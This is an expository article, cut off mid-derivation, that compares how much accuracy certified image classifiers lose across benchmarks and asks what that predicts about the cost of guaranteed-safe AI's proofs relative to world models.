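# Accuracy lost to certification in image classifiers, and what it predicts for guaranteed-safe AI

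## What do certified image classifiers and guaranteed-safe AI have in common?

A certified image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture and comes with a mathematical proof that small changes to the picture cannot alter the label. Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to let an AI system act only when its developers can prove that its actions are acceptable, relative to a mathematical model of the world that accounts for uncertainty. Throughout years of research, certified classifiers have mislabelled more ordinary pictures than uncertified ones. Whether guaranteed-safe AI would have a similar loss of performance depends on how much the two projects have in common.

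### What a proof of robustness covers

Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs trained on labelled examples instead of written rule by rule. Faint, carefully chosen noise can make an accurate network label a panda as a gibbon or a school bus as an ostrich, two stock examples that the online guide *Why Neural Network Verification?* starts from. A person sees no difference between the original picture and the altered one, called an adversarial example, yet the network's reported confidence stays high. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reviews the decade of attacks and defences that followed the discovery of adversarial examples. Some of the defences came with proofs, at first only for toy problems and later for ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs.

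The case for proof rests on the distinction between testing and verification, which Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) borrowed from ordinary engineering in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, while verification means giving convincing reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones that nobody has tried. They traced the weakness of existing defences to a lack of verification.

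A proof must specify exactly which changes it covers, and these make up the perturbation set. In a review of certification methods, de Benito Delgado uses the rule "change each pixel of an image by at most 10/255ths". Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ten steps in either direction. This limit is called the radius. Such a set is too large to check picture by picture. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and if each can take 21 values, the set contains 21^784 pictures, a number with more than a thousand digits.

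For a classifier f and a picture x, a proof of robustness establishes this:

for every x′ in the perturbation set of x, f(x′) = f(x).

This property is usually called local robustness, which the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) defines as a network output that does not vary under small perturbations of bounded size. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so proving local robustness means showing that the chosen label keeps the highest score for every perturbed input in the set.

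The proof covers one picture at a time because no useful classifier can be robust on every picture. If you change a picture of a panda into a picture of a bus in tiny steps, the label must change at some step. The pictures just before and after that step are nearly identical but have different labels, so the classifier is not robust on either. The proof also does not show that the label is correct, so a network can be provably robust on a picture of a cat that it labels a dog.

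### Three accuracies and two losses

Researchers therefore have to measure correctness separately, on a fixed set of test images whose true labels they know. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the label.

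What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test images that the classifier gets right at every point of the perturbation set. For a large network nobody can measure it directly, but the attacked and certified figures hem it in. A successful attack exhibits a picture that fools the classifier, which settles the matter for that test image. A failed attack settles nothing, since a better one may turn up next year, and so attacked accuracy can only overstate the truth. With proofs it is the other way round. A valid proof shows that the image is robust, while the lack of one may reflect only a weak method of proof, so certified accuracy can only understate the truth. Hence:

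certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The last inequality holds because the unaltered picture itself belongs to the perturbation set.

Two quantities derived from these are easy to confuse. The clean-accuracy loss is an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy minus that of a certified one. The certification gap is a single classifier's clean accuracy minus its certified accuracy. Invented figures, in per cent of test images, show how much the two quantities can differ.

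| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Clean-accuracy loss | Certification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Certified | 80 | 62 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| Answers "cat" to everything (ten equally common labels) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 0 |

The classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust and has no certification gap, but it is worthless. The ordinary classifier has no clean-accuracy loss, by definition, and no guarantees. Of the certified classifier's 25-point gap, 18 points come from images whose labels known attacks can flip, so those images are truly fragile. The other 7 points are unresolved, because a stronger attack might break those images or a better proof method might certify them.

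The clean-accuracy loss and the certification gap also affect different people. Anyone who classifies ordinary pictures gets less accurate results, even if they never face an attacker. The certification gap matters to users who want the guarantee, because some pictures don't get one.

### Sound, loose and vacuous

All this assumes that the proofs are correct. A verifier is a program that tries to construct them, and it is sound if it never certifies something false. A sound verifier may still fail to certify something true. The guide *Verification Taxonomy* distinguishes sound methods that always reach a decision from sound methods that may return "unknown". A method that always decides needs time that can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the guide gives its practical range as around 1,000 neurons (a network's small computing units). Methods that may return "unknown" can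 handle networks with millions of neurons. There is still a trade-off between speed and precision. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) write in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that existing verifiers either take too long or lose too much precision to handle a large set of inputs.

The imprecision comes from over-approximation. The verifier replaces the exact set of outputs that the network can produce across the perturbation set with a simpler region that contains all of them and usually some impossible ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term, and not the fact that both terms are the same number, gives a range from −1 to 1. This range is sound because it contains 0, but it is far too wide. The verifier can issue a certificate only if no output in the region gives a rival label, so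 an impossible output can block the certificate even when every possible output gives the right label.

When the region grows wide enough, the guarantee becomes vacuous, meaning it is true but too loose to support any useful conclusion. An example for a classifier is "each label has a probability between 0 and 1", and the equivalent for an AI system that acts is "the probability of harm is at most 1".

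A proof is also sound only for the system it describes. *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper, makes this point against every leading verifier. These programs bound the output of an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but a real machine rounds its numbers, and may round them differently from one run to the next. A correct proof about the ideal network may therefore not hold for the one in use.

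### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

In guaranteed-safe AI, the guarantee depends on mathematical descriptions by design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a family of approaches that share three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

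One of their examples is screening DNA and similar molecules before a machine synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and to accept those with uses for human health. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

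A robustness proof for a classifier needs no world model because it only relates the network's input to its output. The harm from a DNA order, however, comes from what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues add a world model because without one, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, and safety usually depends on outcomes.

Their definition sets three conditions. The specification must encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a guarantee, which may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. The world model should cover every potential effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate those effects.

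That last condition brings the proposal close to certified classification. The world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It has to leave out nothing that might. Some of the uncertainty is Bayesian, meaning that the modeller can put probabilities on the possibilities. Some is Knightian: no defensible probabilities exist, and the modeller can only list what could occur. Human behaviour is their leading case. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check the specification against every one. The world models that the evidence has not ruled out make up the plausible set, and in its strictest form the guarantee for an action a reads:

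for every world model M in the plausible set, the probability of harm from a under M is at most δ,

where δ is the accepted risk. The plausible set stands where the perturbation set stood.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept less strict guarantees. These can use a single world model or a probability distribution over many. With a distribution, an unlikely world has little effect on the result, rather than being enough to rule out a guarantee by itself. They grade verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for a person to read), and they count only levels 8 and above as strong.

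Their calculation shows how such a guarantee can weaken as the number of steps grows. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) proved safe for n steps within the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000, where it is still valid but guarantees almost nothing.

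They argue that research on guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly deliver these guarantees in a feasible way "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". Their closest support for this is a remark about the "safety tax", the burden that tempts developers to skip a safety measure. They reason that rigorous testing starts afresh with every new system, whereas specifications and verification methods could be reused across many systems, reducing the effort per system. This is a reasonable point about the effort of producing proofs, but it doesn't address whether a system with a proof does its job as well as one without, which is where certified classifiers fell short. They list neural network verification among the fields they build on, but the passage does not discuss how much accuracy was lost to it.

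### The argument from precedent

Put the two projects side by side and an argument suggests itself:

1. Certified classification and guaranteed-safe AI both demand a proof over a whole set of possibilities: every altered picture in the perturbation set, every world model in the plausible set.
2. Both rely on sound over-approximation, which withholds certificates from some cases that are in fact fine.
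3. Certified classifiers lost much accuracy, and went on losing it through years of research.
4. So guaranteed-safe AI should expect a similar loss of usefulness.

Two critics of the proposal share the conclusion's pessimism but reach it by a different argument. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools, and that a world model only moves the difficulty, since somebody must still show that it matches reality. He does not mention certified classifiers, and he uses the word "uncompetitive" for a different plan, building verified software instead of generally capable AI.

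In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues from precedents other than image classifiers. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it offered no guarantee about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He concludes from this and from self-driving cars that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Image classifiers are a more favorable precedent because the proofs exist, and the dispute is over how much accuracy is lost to get them.

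The closest anyone comes to this argument is in the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post that summarises a discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal. One participant predicted that simple range-tracking bounds on a large language model would widen until they were vacuous, and pointed to the same problem in tiny models on toy tasks. When told that the AI system could instead supply a proof with each program it wrote, the participant expected the result to be cripplingly uncompetitive. This reasoning uses premise 2 to reach a pessimistic conclusion, but it doesn't draw on the accuracy record of image classifiers.

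The argument's conclusion follows only if certified classifiers lost accuracy because they needed proofs over a whole set and used over-approximation to get them. If the loss came mainly from certified training, which trains a network so that its robustness is easy to prove, then a scheme that leaves the AI system unchanged and checks only the actions it proposes might avoid most of the loss. The first two premises also fit some versions of the proposal better than others. A guarantee that averages over a distribution of world models does not strictly cover a set, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation only where it is feasible.

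Each step can be checked against evidence. Benchmark results show how much accuracy certified classifiers lost and whether the loss is shrinking. Theory and training experiments provide evidence about what caused the loss. For the conclusion, there are a few experiments in which researchers certified actions against an uncertain model and measured how much performance they gave up.

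## How much accuracy do certified image classifiers lose?

The usual test for certified classifiers is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. The best ordinary classifiers label about 99.5% of its test images correctly. Classifiers with proofs of robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value label about 55% correctly, and their proofs cover at most about 40% of the images. With a much smaller set of allowed changes and extra training images, a certified classifier can label 92.7% correctly. The loss depends on the dataset, how the distance between two images is measured, and the largest distance the proofs must cover.

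### Two ways to measure a small change

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Let δ be the list of changes that an attacker makes to those numbers, on a scale where the full range of brightness is 1. Most benchmarks use one of two limits:

- per-value limit: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i
- Euclidean limit: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

Changing every value by the full 8/255 adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A common Euclidean limit is 36/255, or about 0.14, which lets an attacker change a single value by 36 brightness steps or every value by about two thirds of a step. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a score under one can't be converted into a score under the other.

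Spread evenly, a given Euclidean radius also allows less change per value in a larger picture. A radius of 1 comes to 4.6 steps per value on CIFAR-10, but about two thirds of a step on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet.

### Scores under a per-value limit

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared their own training method, AD-CERT, with six others in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. These are the CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of test images.

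| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018), retrained later | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR (2022) | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS/STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

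Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of values that each unit of the network can take across the perturbation set, and trains the network so that the correct label scores highest even at the worst ends of those ranges. SABR, TAPS/STAPS and MTL-IBP combine such ranges with training on actual attacks. CC-DIST and AD-CERT train the certified network to imitate a second network that resists attacks but has no proof of robustness. SortNet instead uses an architecture that limits how much the output can change when the input changes.

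At 8/255 the first six methods have almost the same certified accuracy. AD-CERT certifies 0.56 points more than IBP, or 56 more of the 10,000 test images, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.2 points higher. The true gain since 2018 is probably larger than the table suggests, because Melis and colleagues took the IBP row from CTBench, a library whose developers retrained older methods and generally got better results than the original papers had reported. Better training of the old method accounts for part of that gain. SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, and none of the conventional networks has matched it.

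Progress has been much faster at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose by 9.1 points between IBP and AD-CERT and clean accuracy rose by 11.7 points. SortNet loses its advantage at this radius and certifies barely more images than IBP.

A stronger verifier would not raise the 8/255 scores by much. In a second run of AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 53.49%, an attacked accuracy of 36.46% and a certified accuracy of 35.60%. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than one point. The other 17 points of the certification gap come from images that the model classifies correctly but that a known attack can make it misclassify. At 2/255, a better verifier could add at most about three points.

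The other two datasets in the comparison differ greatly in difficulty. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, certified networks lose almost no accuracy. AD-CERT labels 98.85% of the digits correctly and certifies 93.98% at a radius of 0.3, or 76 brightness steps. IBP was already within 0.2 points of that certified score, so MNIST has little room left for improvement. TinyImageNet has 200 categories, and its test radius is only 1/255. AD-CERT raises clean accuracy there from IBP's 26.77% to 40.06%, and certified accuracy from 19.82% to 28.19%.

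### Scores under a Euclidean limit

The leading proofs for Euclidean distance use a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) and chooses the label by its sign. If the classifier's Lipschitz constant is at most K, moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. The sign cannot flip until the input has moved by |f(x)|/K, so the proof covers every change shorter than that. With a score of 0.6 and K = 2, for example, the certified radius is 0.3. When there are more than two labels, the proof compares the winning label with each other label and takes the smallest radius.

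This calculation needs only one pass through the network, but it depends on a good bound on K. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore use layers that preserve distances almost exactly, which keeps the product tight.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such a network to two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and compares it with earlier designs. Some of the networks also trained on pictures from an image generator. The last four columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

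| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (2022) | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley, larger and retrained | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 | – |
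| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet (2023) | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet, trained for radius 1 | no | 18.8 | – | – | – | 14.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

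For networks trained without generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 61.4% in 2021 to 73.2% in 2026, about 2.4 points a year, while clean accuracy rose about two points a year. With generated images, the 2026 figure is 81.7%, twenty points above the 2021 network. New layer designs account for only a small part of that gain. When researchers put the 2021 Cayley layer into a network three times as large and trained it on generated images, its certified accuracy was 77.7%. Data, size and training recipe together therefore added 16 points with the same kind of layer, and LipNeXt, itself a much larger network, added the last four.

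Progress is slower at the larger radii. Among networks trained without generated images, AOL, from 2022, still has the best certified accuracy at 108/255, but it gives up a great deal of clean accuracy to get it. With generated images, LipNeXt beats the retrained Cayley network by only 1.5 points at that radius.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 35.0% to 41.2% in three years. Hu and colleagues report a three-point lead over earlier work at this radius. That is true compared with networks trained without generated images, but BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind.

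Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose more, from 14.2% to 22.4%, and clean accuracy more than doubled. However, LipNeXt's 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy come from different networks, because Hu and colleagues trained a separate one for each radius. A user therefore has to choose the radius before training. Choosing radius 1 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, even though a change of that size is still tiny when spread over a whole photograph.

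### Higher scores from weaker guarantees

Much higher ImageNet scores come from randomized smoothing, which gives a probabilistic certificate. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the label of the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

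R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The standard procedure estimates a lower bound for p using 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues describe in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). The bound holds only at a chosen confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz proof has no such error rate.

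Sampling also caps the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is only known to exceed about 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but lowers accuracy. Smoothing also needs special training, because a network not trained on noisy images mislabels too many copies to earn useful certificates. Lin and colleagues point out that this training can reduce clean accuracy.

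*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared plain smoothing with newer variants and with HyCAS, the paper's own network, which adds randomness inside its layers. On CIFAR-10, plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 60.2% of images at radius 0.25, and HyCAS certified 70.1%. On ImageNet the figures were 48.7% and 63.9%. Doubling the noise lowered plain smoothing's accuracy at radius 0, which is close to clean accuracy, by about ten points on both datasets.

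GENELLIPS, another 2026 method, scores higher on CIFAR-10. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, report 90.14% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 84.5% at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. The method starts from a large pretrained image network and computes a certified radius from the network's local Lipschitz constant, as LipNeXt does from a global one. But the experiments use an estimate of that constant from a tool called CLEVER, without proof that the true value is no larger. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, so these scores cannot be ranked alongside those of sound methods.

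For ImageNet at radius 1, Emmanouilidis and colleagues list certified accuracy of 45.7% for GENELLIPS and 67.0% for DensePure, a 2022 method that uses an image generator to remove the noise before classifying. HyCAS reaches 41.1%. GENELLIPS and HyCAS are the two newest methods, yet both are more than 20 points behind DensePure. DensePure also certifies three times as many images as LipNeXt, which gives a deterministic proof. But in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' comparison, DensePure took 36 minutes to certify one image, against three minutes for plain smoothing.

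### Loss compared with which classifier?

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifier serves as the reference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the loss for 186 networks that were trained to resist attacks but have no proof that they do. The networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel compared each network with the best ordinary classifier on record, the median ordinary classifier, and an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. The losses below are averages in percentage points.

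| Test | Networks | Clean | Attacked | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-value 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, per-value 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, per-value 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

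On ImageNet, the accuracy loss is half as large when measured against an ordinary classifier of the same architecture as when measured against the best ordinary classifier, at 91.0%. The larger figure is what a user gives up by choosing a robust network over the best one available. Part of that loss has nothing to do with robustness, because the record holders are larger and trained on more data. CoCa, which set the 91.0% record in 2022, was first trained on billions of other images. The smaller figure is closer to the accuracy lost to robust training itself, so it is more useful for predicting how much performance would be lost to guarantees in another field.

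The same-architecture figures also have weaknesses. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, nobody had published the accuracy of the identical architecture without robust training, so Bunzel used a related one. One of these substitutes is smaller than the robust networks it is compared with, which probably understates their loss. With exact matches only, the losses on CIFAR-10 rise slightly, to 7.9 and 4.0 points, and the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, though only ten networks remain there. Some of the robust networks were also trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which hides part of the loss.

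The accuracy a certified classifier loses depends on which ordinary classifier it is compared with. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 45.8 points below that of the best ordinary classifier at 8/255 and 20.3 points below at 2/255. But AD-CERT is a small seven-layer network. Melis and colleagues got 89.89% from the same architecture in a side experiment without certified training. An ordinary network of this design might do better still, so the loss for this architecture is at least 36.2 points at 8/255 and 10.7 at 2/255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt at 36/255 is 34.0 points below the record and 25.6 below the median ordinary classifier. Hu and colleagues give no score for an ordinary network of the same design, so the share of this loss due to certification is unknown.

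Certified networks lose much more accuracy than networks trained only to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean and 75.28% attacked accuracy, while SortNet has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. The difference between 75.28% and 40.39% overstates the gap in true robustness, because attacked accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The 39-point gap in clean accuracy doesn't have this problem, but some of it may come from differences in the networks' size and training data.

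Networks without proofs have also improved faster in the harder settings. Their average clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the last year that Bunzel covers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024, with most of the gain after 2022. Ordinary classifiers had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019, so they had little left to gain over that period.

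### How much a single score can be trusted

Most certified accuracies come from one trained network, and a second network trained the same way might score differently. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They stopped training each copy once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on the same 100 test images for every copy, with a limit of five minutes per image.

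The copies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But their certified robustness at radius 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst copies were 83 points apart. On a second dataset, Mars photographs classified by whether they show frost, that standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Picking the best copy would not reliably fix this. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the copies that did well on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other, but for the Mars photographs the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31.

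Le and Cao also looked at eleven papers on certified robustness published between 2019 and 2026, including the LipNeXt paper. The largest gains these papers claim range from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing because the variation between seeds is larger.

Le and Cao's experiment does not quite support that conclusion. The ten copies had ordinary training, whereas the papers on certified robustness mostly study networks trained to be certifiable. The radius of 0.007 is less than two brightness steps, while AD-CERT's proofs on MNIST cover radii of 0.1 and 0.3. Le and Cao also chose radii at which average certified robustness falls from high to low, where small differences between copies decide whether many images are certified. The 28.9-point figure is therefore a reason for caution about verifying ordinary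 networks, and is probably far too large for the networks in the tables above.

Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT, a certified training method, twice on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The certified accuracies differed by 0.12 points at 2/255 and 0.24 points at 8/255. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread, but they suggest it is small for this method.

Results vary more when a different team repeats the work. CC-DIST's inventor reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained it themselves. They attribute the difference mainly to the network that CC-DIST imitates, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow it. AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST at this radius is 0.5 points using the published score and 5.4 points using Melis and colleagues' score.

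Differences of a few tenths of a point, like those between the conventional networks at 8/255, are too small to rank the methods. SortNet's 4.6-point lead at 8/255 and the 9.1-point gain at 2/255 since IBP are much larger than the difference between the two AD-CERT runs. Only the 9.1-point gain is also clearly larger than the 4.8-point difference between two teams' results for CC-DIST.

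## Why does proving robustness cost accuracy?

A certified classifier can lose accuracy for three reasons. Robustness and accuracy may be hard to combine in any classifier, even one that doesn't have to be certified. The verifier's bound may be too loose to certify some images on which the network is robust. And developers may train the network differently so that a loose bound is good enough, which can make the network less accurate.

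A loose verification bound lowers certified accuracy, but it cannot lower clean accuracy by itself, because running a verifier on an ordinary network does not change the network's predictions. The loss of clean accuracy must therefore come from requiring robustness or from changing the network to make it certifiable, although loose bounds may be why the network has to be changed.

### A loose bound in a network with two units

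Take a network whose input is a single number x, and a picture at x = 0 whose perturbation set runs from −1 to 1. The network has two units:

h₁ = relu(x + 1)

h₂ = relu(x + 2)

The function relu leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The network's margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival:

margin = h₂ − w × h₁

Here w is a weight, one of the numbers that training adjusts. The label is correct wherever the margin is positive.

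Suppose w = 1. Within the perturbation set, h₁ = x + 1 and h₂ = x + 2, so the margin is 1 everywhere and the network is robust.

Interval bounds give a different answer. They put h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 3. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 1 − 2 = −1, from the smallest h₂ and the largest h₁. Those two values can never occur together, because h₂ is smallest at x = −1 and h₁ is largest at x = 1. But the ranges don't record which x produces each value, so the method can't rule out the combination, and a robust network gets no certificate.

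For any positive w, the interval bound is 1 − 2w, which is above zero only if w is below 1/2. The true smallest margin stays above zero until w reaches 3/2. If training rewards a high interval bound, it will push w below 1/2, which changes the function the network computes. For example, the margin is flat at w = 1, but at w = 0.4 it is 1.6 + 0.6x, which grows with x.

This change can reduce accuracy. If a second picture at x = 3 has the other label, its margin should be negative. That margin is 5 − 4w, so the network labels the second picture correctly only if w is above 5/4. With w = 1.4 it labels both pictures correctly, and neither label changes if x moves by up to 1. With w below 1/2 it mislabels the second picture. Training on the interval bound therefore moved w away from a value that made the network both accurate and robust.

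The same function could be bounded exactly if the network computed it differently. At w = 1.4 the margin equals 0.6 − 0.4x, and a network that computed this in one step would get an exact interval bound of 0.2 for the first picture. More generally, a 2020 theorem shows that interval-certified networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites this theorem as evidence of how far practice falls short of the theoretical limit. The difficulty is getting training to find networks that approximate the function well and can also be certified with intervals.

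### Why a better verifier is not enough

One remedy would be to leave the network unchanged and compute a tighter bound. In the example, a verifier that writes each unit as an expression in x finds that h₂ − h₁ = 1 and issues the certificate.

Fast verifiers lose precision at relu units whose input can be either negative or positive within the perturbation set. Relu is not a single straight line across that range, so these verifiers enclose its graph in a simpler region, called a relaxation. If the input z can range from −1 to 1, the tightest convex region is a triangle that allows outputs from relu(z) up to (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5.

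Now suppose that two units both compute relu(x), and that the margin is 0.4 plus the first unit minus the second. The units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.4. A verifier that applies the triangle relaxation to each unit separately has to allow for the first being 0 while the second is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.1. This is much tighter than the −0.6 from plain intervals, but it still doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

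Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of fast verifiers can do no better than the best possible relaxation of this kind. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute that optimum for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some normally and some for robustness. The optimum was only slightly better than an existing fast verifier. The smallest label-changing alteration that attacks found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the optimum could prove. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, but the optimum also fell well short of the true answer where an exact verifier could compute it.

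One way past this limit is a stronger relaxation of single units, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses to certify substantially more than the triangle allows. Another is to split the problem into cases. In the example with two equal units, both are 0 when x is negative and both equal x when it is positive, so the margin is 0.4 in each case and the proof succeeds. Leading verifiers combine relaxations with such splits, but each split can double the number of cases, so 30 uncertain units may require a billion.

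Ordinary training and training on attacks both leave too many units uncertain for exact verification to work at a useful scale. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a leading verifier on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. It certified none of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Salman and colleagues note that exact verifiers are much faster on networks trained with a bound, which is why developers turned to changing the network.

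### Training the network to suit the bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong labels on the training pictures. Certified training adds a penalty for wrong labels that the verifier's bound cannot rule out.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain intervals could serve as the bound. Their method describes each interval by its centre and its radius, half its width, and updates both at every layer:

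new centre = W × centre + b

new radius = |W| × radius

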